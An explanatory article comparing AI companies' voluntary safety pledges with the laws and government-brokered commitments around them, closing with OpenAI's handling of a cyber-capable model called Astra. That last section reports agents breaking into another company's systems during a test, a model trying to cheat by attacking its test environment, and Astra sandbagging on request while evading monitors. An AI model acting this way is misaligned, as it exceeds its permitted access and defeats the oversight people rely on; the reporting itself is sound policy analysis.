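# Corporate AI Safety Pledges Beyond Government Requirements

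## What is an independent AI safety pledge, and what is the government baseline?

An AI safety pledge is a public commitment by an AI company to do, or not do, something that no law requires in order to make its systems safer. Companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to let outsiders probe them for weaknesses, and to publish the results. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all made such pledges and cite them as evidence that they act responsibly.

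Companies came up with some of these promises themselves, while governments drafted others and invited companies to sign them. An outsider learns little about how a company differs from its competitors if it promises what the law already requires, or what the White House asked of all of them the year before.

The government baseline is what laws require of a company, plus the voluntary commitments that a government has drafted or negotiated. Such a commitment is called a brokered pledge once companies sign it. An independent pledge is one that a company or group of companies makes outside any government list of commitments. Its additionality is the part that goes beyond both the baseline and what the company already did. For example, a company that has paid hackers for years to report flaws in its products adds nothing by pledging to keep paying them, even if no government ever raised the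 matter.

AI safety commitments can be roughly ranked by who can stop a company from backing out, or would object if it did. A company can change its own promises, such as the additional list Microsoft published in 2023, without anyone's approval. In a joint industry pledge, several companies adopt the same text, so a company that withdraws does so in front of its rivals. Abandoning a pledge brokered by government also disappoints officials, who may be able to regulate the company, buy from it or restrict its exports. Last comes a legal duty, which only lawmakers or courts can lift. This ranking doesn't measure how demanding a commitment is, since a company can promise on its own to stop training a dangerous model, while a statute may only require it to publish a document.

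### The brokered lists, from 2023 to June 2026

The first major American list dates from July 2023, when President Joe Biden's White House announced eight commitments with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More companies joined that September. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, using both staff and outsiders;
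2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
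8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments bind companies much more firmly than others. For example, an outsider can check whether a company published a report with a new model, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking the eighth commitment.

Three clauses in the preamble matter more here than most of the eight commitments. One lets individual companies "make additional commitments beyond those included here", so the government treated the eight as a minimum that independent pledges could exceed. Another limits the model-specific commitments to models more powerful than the company's most advanced one at the time, so those commitments did not cover products then on sale. In the last, the companies state that they intend the commitments to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

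In May 2024 the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom brought companies from several continents into a similar arrangement, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework, its own rules for testing its frontier models (those about as capable as the best that exist) and responding to the results. Each also undertook to set thresholds, levels of risk at which it would add safeguards or, if no safeguard sufficed, not develop or deploy the model. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper ranks the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares and says it probably reflects weeks of negotiation with the companies. It suggests that companies prefer flexible frameworks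 because these let each one decide according to its own products and business model, and does not take the light text as proof that they wanted to do as little as possible.

The third arrangement arose from Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and to which Anthropic gave only restricted access in April 2026. The Trump administration had until then opposed most AI regulation, but according to CSIS, it now considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government review before release. The executive order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the federal government access to their models before deployment. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, signed evaluation agreements with Google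 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 12 June the government also used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Mythos and its sibling model Fable. The framework was voluntary, but a company deciding whether to join it that summer had just seen the government use a compulsory power against a competitor.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

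The most recent brokered pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump posted the text on Truth Social that evening. The pledge is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This second name reflects the president's vocabulary, as he signed an order the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

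The accord fits on one page. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" nearly in full:

1. Each company puts internal controls in place to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
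2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

A company that ignores all four commitments faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. However, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

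This pledge seems better described as brokered than as a joint industry promise, though the industry wrote more of its own baseline than the White House letterhead suggests. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) pieces together the rest from press accounts. The two men sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people who knew about the meeting told Politico that administration officials had also helped shape the text. The president signed it as well.

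Opinions on the accord divided quickly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) as a positive step in many ways and a path towards a self-regulation standard, though he considered other questions about governing frontier AI still open. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center answered that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. This bears directly on additionality, because the accord moved those measures into the baseline without necessarily changing what anyone did.

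The September text's main omission was dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines they agreed on.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
| --- | --- |
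| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

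The dates make the accord easier to check, since by the new year an outsider should be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. However, the dates are less binding than the table might suggest. The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work, and the pledges remain voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies "aim" to hold the board meeting, which is weaker than the statement's wording that they "committed" to the internal standards.

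The order of the dates is also a little odd. Strictly speaking, an external audit measures a company against a stated standard, but here the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so unless the task force or the auditors insist on a common standard for all six companies, each could be audited against its own.

### What the law requires

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the legal part of the baseline comes from US states and the European Union. Three laws matter most for these companies.

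- **California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty to publish safety protocols and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
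- **The EU AI Act**, which the European Union enacted in June 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks these pose; its Code of Practice is a voluntary document that spells out how a company can show that it complies.

The Code of Practice combines voluntary and mandatory elements, since companies can choose whether to sign it but must meet the legal duties behind it. California's SB 53 also combines the two. It requires a company to have a safety framework but lets the company decide much of what goes into it, so a framework required by law can contain the company's own promises.

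CSIS compared nine texts, including failed bills and the Seoul commitments, and found four requirements in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with parts removed), assessing the model's dangerous abilities, and reducing the risks found. As of late 2026, a company that announces any of these four in general terms is describing the baseline. A more specific pledge can still go beyond it, for instance by setting a stricter threshold than the law requires or adding a test that no regulator has asked for.

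### Why the baseline moves

Publishing a safety framework went from one company's initiative to a legal obligation in about two years. None of the eight commitments of 2023 required a framework, so when Anthropic published one that September, it was an independent pledge that clearly went beyond the government baseline. Eight months later, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same. In September 2025, California made it a duty for large developers. A large developer that promotes its framework as a pledge today is claiming credit for something it must do anyway.

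Progress on outside auditing has been less steady. The 2023 list included external red-teaming and rewards for finding bugs, but no company promised an independent check on whether its controls worked. California legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York legislators did much the same with the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both final laws require only that a developer disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois then approved a bill, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory. By autumn 2026, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, had identified three states that had laid the groundwork for such audits. A promise to hire an external auditor would have gone well beyond the American baseline in 2024. After the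 accord, the same promise from OpenAI or Meta in January 2027 would only show whether the company had met a deadline it agreed with the White House.

Companies help change the government baseline. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the state bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators to draw on. When such a proposal becomes law, the company's pledge no longer goes beyond what is required, although the company has changed nothing, and it would be unfair to hold that against it. There is also a risk that companies pledge only what they find comfortable and lawmakers then copy it. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong resistance from industry. None of the newer bills in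 California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

The baseline can also fall. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his administration wants a federal law that would override them. If courts or Congress struck down SB 53 and put nothing similar in its place, publishing a framework in the United States would become voluntary again. Even if the law stands, its requirements are not settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines choices that California still faces in implementing SB 53 more than a year after it passed.

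A claim that a pledge goes beyond the government baseline must specify a date and often a jurisdiction. American state laws concentrate on catastrophes, which they define by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A pledge to test a model's ability to manipulate voters could therefore go beyond what California requires but not beyond what the EU requires.

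In 2023, the companies said their eight commitments would last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", but they did not specify whose regulations. Laws in California and New York now cover some of those issues, such as public reporting on safety, but largely leave out others, such as research on bias. A signatory and its critics could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it is still bound by the rest of the 2023 commitments.

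## What does a pledge add? Microsoft's fourteen commitments of 2023

When the White House announced its eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, Microsoft endorsed all of them and published fourteen of its own. Half of Microsoft's commitments largely overlap with the government's, and another three only promise support for rules that a government would have to make.

*Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023) is still a good case for showing what a pledge adds. Some of the commitments were new, and more than three years have passed, long enough to see which ones left public evidence.

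### Four questions to ask of a pledge

An outsider who wants to know what a pledge adds can ask:

1. Is the promise already in the government baseline?
2. Was the company already doing it?
3. Does it bind the company to act, or only express support for a policy?
4. Could an outsider tell whether the company had done it?

Questions 1 and 2 follow from the definition of additionality. The other two matter because an entirely new promise can still be worth little to the public if it doesn't require the company to do anything, or if no one outside the company can tell whether it did.

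Microsoft's list should be compared with the American baseline of July 2023, which was mostly the White House list. No US law at the time dealt specifically with frontier models.

Companies often answer question 2 through their choice of verb. Microsoft promised that it "will continue to test its AI systems" before release, and it had run an AI red team since 2018. A promise to continue changes nothing on the day it is made, but it has some value because a company that has made one will find it harder to stop quietly.

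Question 4 is partly about who receives the evidence. Microsoft, together with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to update the White House at the end of 2023 on progress towards standards for evaluating AI risks. That promise has a deadline and a named recipient, which is more than most have. But if the update never came, probably nobody outside the White House and the four companies would know.

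### Sorting the fourteen commitments

The table sorts the commitments into those that overlap with the White House list, those that promise new conduct, and those that promise support for policy. The numbering is Microsoft's. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI.

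| Group | Microsoft's commitment | Closest item on the White House list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 1. Red-team high-risk systems before release, using experts independent of the product team | Red-teaming |
| Overlap | 2. Work on evaluation standards in a forum with other developers | Sharing information about risks |
| Overlap | 3. Mark AI-generated media so that people can trace their origin | Watermarks and similar tools |
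| Overlap | 6. Find and reduce cybersecurity risks in AI products | Protecting model weights; rewarding reports of vulnerabilities |
| Overlap | 7. Join an approved exchange of information about security threats | Sharing information about risks |
| Overlap | 10. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document what systems can and cannot do | Public reports on capabilities and limits |
| Overlap | 11. Invest more in giving outside academics access to models | Research on societal risks |
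| New conduct | 4. Implement the NIST framework and attest to this in customer contracts | None |
| New conduct | 5. Write a safety plan before training a highly capable model; build "safety brakes" into AI that controls critical infrastructure | None |
| New conduct | 12. Explore joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme to give researchers access to computing power and models | Research on societal risks, loosely |
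| New conduct | 13. Publish an annual transparency report on how the company governs AI | Public reports, but on individual models |
| Policy support | 8. Support a licensing regime for highly capable models | None |
| Policy support | 9. Support "know-your-customer" rules, under which providers of powerful AI must know who is using it | None |
| Policy support | 14. Support a national registry of high-risk AI systems that the public can inspect | None |

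Some of these placements are debatable. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* lists AI-specific cybersecurity practices among the company's additions, although the White House had already asked companies to protect their model weights. Microsoft did go into more detail, promising, for example, to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable".

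A promise that overlaps with the government's list can add something if it is more specific. The White House asked companies to develop ways of identifying AI-generated images. Microsoft named two products, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) reports that Bing Image Creator was labelling its images automatically by October. For an outsider, this pledge is better than several that have no counterpart on the government's list, because anyone could generate an image and look for the label.

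Microsoft has also tried to keep the two lists apart. Before the AI Safety Summit of 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Microsoft's reply, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023), shows at the start of each section which of the company's July commitments the section relates to, with the ones it added independently in blue. This is helpful because few readers would sort the commitments themselves.

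The shorter progress update that Microsoft published at the same time is less careful, because it credits all five steps it describes to the White House commitments. One step was to link the company's rules for secure software development to its rules for responsible AI. Microsoft had promised the same thing in commitment 6 of its own list, so the work could count towards either list, but an outsider adding up the company's achievements should count it only once.

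Government officials also prompted some of Microsoft's additions, though these still count as independent pledges. *Governing AI*, the company's May 2023 policy paper, described several of its commitments as a response to a recent White House call for action from AI companies. The paper already contained the promise of an annual transparency report and the proposals for licensing and know-your-customer rules, so July brought fewer new promises than the length of the list implies. Microsoft had not yet published a transparency report, however, so publishing one would still be a new step.

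Several of the strictest promises applied to models that Microsoft had not built. In 2023 it relied on OpenAI for its frontier models. For those, it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results and to draw on OpenAI's system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a model. Microsoft promised outside red-teaming before release only for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future", and a safety plan only for those that it built. Similarly, a company can't break the promise about safety brakes if it never builds AI to run a power grid or water system. This doesn't make the promises insincere, but they required little of Microsoft until it trained large models of its own.

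### What became of the promises by 2026

The next table applies the four questions to seven of the commitments and adds the public record up to early September 2026.

| Commitment | In the baseline in 2023? | Already doing it? | Binds Microsoft to act? | Could an outsider tell? | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual transparency report | Only for individual models | No | Yes | Yes | Reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
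| NIST attestation in contracts | No | Partly | Yes | Customers could | No public evidence found |
| Safety plan before training | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No public evidence found |
| Outside red team for its own models, with summaries | Largely | Not yet | Yes | Only if Microsoft publishes | Outside testing reported; no public evidence found of summaries |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | No | No | Only to "explore" it | Yes | Microsoft takes part |
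| Licensing regime | No | Yes, since May 2023 | No | Hardly | Repeated in October 2023; absent from the 2026 report |
| National registry | No | Unclear | No | Hardly | Absent from the 2026 report |

"No public evidence found" is a weaker finding than "broken". The finding rests mainly on Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the most obvious place for the company to report that it had kept a promise. The evidence could still be in a customer's contract, a model card or another company policy.

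Microsoft has kept its promise to publish an **annual transparency report**. The first report came out in May 2024 (Hutson and Crampton, 2025, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*), the second on 20 June 2025 (MSPoweruser, 2025, *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*), and the third at the start of September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). One report has appeared in each calendar year, but the gaps between them were about 13 and then 14 months. If every gap from now on lasted 14 months, no report would appear in 2028, though two gaps are too few to establish a trend.

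The content also matches Microsoft's promise to describe its governance and provide case studies of how it works in practice. The 2026 report includes detailed case studies of an image model, an office agent and a health assistant. According to the report, the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, such as systems that affect access to healthcare.

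Microsoft doesn't say how many products the reviewers stopped or delayed, though outsiders would most like to know how often those reviews changed anything. The report also doesn't go through the fourteen commitments one by one, so readers have to work out for themselves which parts relate to which pledge. Neither omission breaks the promise, since Microsoft never said which figures it would publish.

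**The contract attestation.** In June 2023 Redmond Channel Partner (2023) reported that Microsoft would "attest to how we are implementing" the NIST framework, as part of a customer assurance programme that was still taking shape. The July list was more definite and put the attestation in customer contracts. Microsoft had helped develop the framework and described its own internal standard as closely aligned with it. Most of what the pledge added was therefore the contract, which would give each customer a written statement from the company.

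Microsoft also urged the federal government to require similar statements from companies that sold the government AI for critical decisions, a rule that would also cover Microsoft's competitors. There is nothing wrong with that, and a company is more persuasive when it follows its own advice. But the promise probably suited Microsoft's business as well as its safety policy.

By 2026 Microsoft was organising its work on AI risk around the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which is good evidence for the first half of the commitment, implementing the framework. There is no public evidence for the second half, the attestation in contracts. The company reports certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for at least nine products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. An audit-based certificate is arguably worth more than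 a supplier's statement about itself, but this one concerns a different standard. A customer would still have to check the contract for the attestation Microsoft promised in 2023.

**Safety plans.** Microsoft promised that before it began training a highly capable model, it would write a plan setting out the measures to keep the training safe, but it did not promise to show the plan to anyone.

This promise may now apply. In August 2026 Microsoft opened a public preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model of its own. The 2026 report says that the developers identified harmful content, cyber misuse and the risks of autonomous action as the main dangers, and that selected customers tried the model first. It does not mention a safety plan written before training. Microsoft could have fully kept the promise by writing a plan without publishing it. It could also argue that the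 promise did not require a plan for this model, because the 2023 list does not define "highly capable" and the company describes MAI-Thinking-1 as medium-sized. Since February 2025 Microsoft has also had a safety framework, which may serve some of the same purposes.

**Outside red teams.** Microsoft promised that at least one independent outside expert would organise or carry out attacks on its own highly capable models before release, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The company would then share summaries with "key stakeholders", taking security into account. In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it was still "building out external red-teaming capacity".

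That capacity now seems to exist. In the year before the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that know about severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has agreements with the US and British government bodies that test advanced models, and it funds 18 university laboratories to study AI safety and security.

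These figures show effort across the company but don't link it to particular models. The report gives the most detail on two image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 without its safety filters, then with them, then against a public benchmark. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 images by hand and judged only "a very small number" potentially harmful. These results are useful, but they come from Microsoft's own teams and mostly don't include rates. The report does not summarise any outside red team's findings on Microsoft's own models.

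In Commitment 10, Microsoft also promised documentation for its own foundation models that would include summarised red-teaming results. It has since published model cards, including one for MAI-Image-1. But Microsoft presents that card as part of meeting the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, so an outsider can no longer tell whether the company published it because of the 2023 pledge or the newer law.

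**Licensing and the other policy promises.** The licensing proposal was detailed. Microsoft wanted a new regulator, and a threshold based on a model's capabilities or on the computing power behind it. Developers above the threshold would have to:

- notify the regulator before large training runs;
- assess the model for dangerous capabilities;
- have internal and external experts test it at several points before release;
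- monitor it afterwards.

Operators of AI data centres would also need licences. That requirement would have covered Microsoft, which ran the machines OpenAI used to train its models.

Three months later Microsoft went further and supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime". The 2026 transparency report doesn't discuss the licensing of models. On regulation more broadly, it mentions concerns that overly prescriptive rules could slow innovation and that gaps in the rules could undermine trust. This omission doesn't show that Microsoft changed its mind, because a report on a company's internal practices is not the natural place to argue for a new law.

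The same report does not discuss the national registry or know-your-customer rules for AI services either. It describes an internal registry where teams record the AI applications they deploy, but the registry in the 2023 commitments was to be a government website that anyone could search. On know-your-customer rules, the only step Microsoft said it would take itself was to adopt tools for tracing AI-generated content, which Commitment 3 already covered.

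**Research access.** Microsoft promised only to collaborate with the National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency, "to explore" taking part in a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. A few meetings would have fulfilled that promise, but Microsoft joined the pilot and now supplies it with cloud computing, models and technical help. In 2025 it also began a closer partnership for large scientific projects in fields such as materials science and semiconductor design.

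The related promise to invest more in academic research is harder to judge, because the 2023 list gave no starting sum from which to measure an increase. Microsoft's grants of September 2023 supported 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries, while a newer programme on AI agents supports twelve. The programmes differ, so comparing these numbers doesn't show whether investment rose or fell.

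### What the wording commits a company to

Some of Microsoft's commitments are easier to check than others. One is that it "will release an annual transparency report". Only Microsoft can produce that report, and anyone can see if a year passes without one. Another is that it "will support the development of a licensing regime", and it is hard to say what would break that commitment. Microsoft arguably kept it in the same document, where it spent more than a page explaining how licensing should work. It could also oppose every licensing bill that reached Congress and still maintain that it was waiting for a better one.

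Promises of policy support can still have value, because a company can't license itself and a rule that binds every developer may do more for safety than one company's good behaviour. Legislators may also find it easier to pass rules if a large company that would be constrained by them argues for them in public. But licences can be harder for small competitors to obtain than for Microsoft, so supporting them isn't necessarily a sacrifice. The best evidence of support would be the company's lobbying on bills, which the 2023 commitment doesn't mention.

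A firmly worded promise is not enough unless people outside the company can see the result. "We will produce a safety plan" commits Microsoft to act as clearly as the promise of an annual report does, but only Microsoft is certain to see the plan. The promise to "key stakeholders" has a similar problem because Microsoft decides who they are and could fulfil it by sending a summary to a single customer.

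Weak wording doesn't mean a company will do little, either, as the research pilot shows. In these examples, the wording is a better guide to whether outsiders can check a promise than to whether the company will keep it. Readers of a new pledge might therefore treat vague items as unknown rather than as likely failures, and give credit once there is evidence that the company has kept them.

Fairly small changes would have made several of the fourteen commitments checkable. Microsoft could have promised to publish the standard contract clause on the NIST framework, to announce the completion date and model name for each safety plan, and to state its position on every federal bill that proposed to license AI models. None of these promises would have required the company to reveal how to attack a model, and that risk is the main safety reason for keeping some test results private.

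## What do companies promise in their own safety frameworks?

Companies' published safety frameworks cover rare, very severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while other company policies cover problems like bias. Even where the law requires a framework, as in California, its tests, thresholds and exceptions are largely the company's own promises.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Their absence suggests that outsiders have no full set of published rules to hold them to, though they may still test for safety. The list still includes the version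 of its policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so it would miss any framework published since then.

### How a framework works

The frameworks differ in vocabulary, but most of them come down to the same six steps.

1. The company names the risks it will watch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
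2. It sets a threshold for each risk, usually by describing what a model would have to be able to do. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical level creates a danger with no precedent.
3. It tests the model. The testers try to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and adds expert or laboratory studies when the results call for them.
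4. It compares the results with the threshold. Testers can miss abilities that users later discover, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold", which is meant to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and protecting the weights from theft.
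6. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company records the decision. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

Companies borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five criteria, and notes that its two reports parallel Anthropic's.

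Step 1 matters because the later steps apply only to the risks it lists. OpenAI used to track persuasion, but removed it in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", so a model that was unusually good at manipulating people could trigger its framework but not OpenAI's.

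### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026). The Anthropic column draws on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A misaligned model is one that acts on goals its developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
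| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| How it defines thresholds | Mostly in words; for AI research, partly as a doubling of the pace of progress | Mostly in words; for AI research, partly as a fivefold speed-up | As the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm |
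| When it must assess again | Risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis for significantly more capable models | When a new or changed deployment could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model; later versions only after a material change |
| What must happen at a threshold | Carry out the company's own plan for that risk and explain why the benefits justify the risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" before outside release; secure the weights adequately |
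| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | A "governance function" can exempt small, low-risk releases from the full assessment |
| How the text can change | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Company leadership decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Periodic review; the company expects the text to "evolve substantially" |

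The rules on repeating assessments differ most in how easily an outsider can check them. If Anthropic published no risk report for seven months, anyone could see that it was late. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to assess a model again only when they judge that it has changed enough. Google DeepMind has to reassess a new version of an existing model only if it has meaningful new abilities and the company believes these could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. This approach seems reasonable for companies that often release small updates, but an outsider who sees no new assessment can't tell whether the model barely changed or the company misjudged the change.

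However, Anthropic's schedule sets deadlines for reports, which can rely on older tests. The 2024 version of its policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promise to publish different things. Anthropic promises reports on all its publicly deployed models, including its view of the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. It may remove sensitive passages but must disclose each removal. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked risk and its reasons for releasing the model, but only for major deployments. It may shorten or redact this material.

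### One threshold in use: OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, to an unreleased model called Astra.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

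On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a conclusion the company had reached about its model Astra the night before: "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's framework requires it to act when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if it is not yet certain. The company therefore paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

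On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. The pause was partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

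On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

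In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

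On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released Astra but initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it could perform badly on purpose when testers told it to, without the monitors noticing.

The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed a valuable model, used a lot of computing power on monitoring and restricted access to what it was selling. It also published results that made the model look dangerous.

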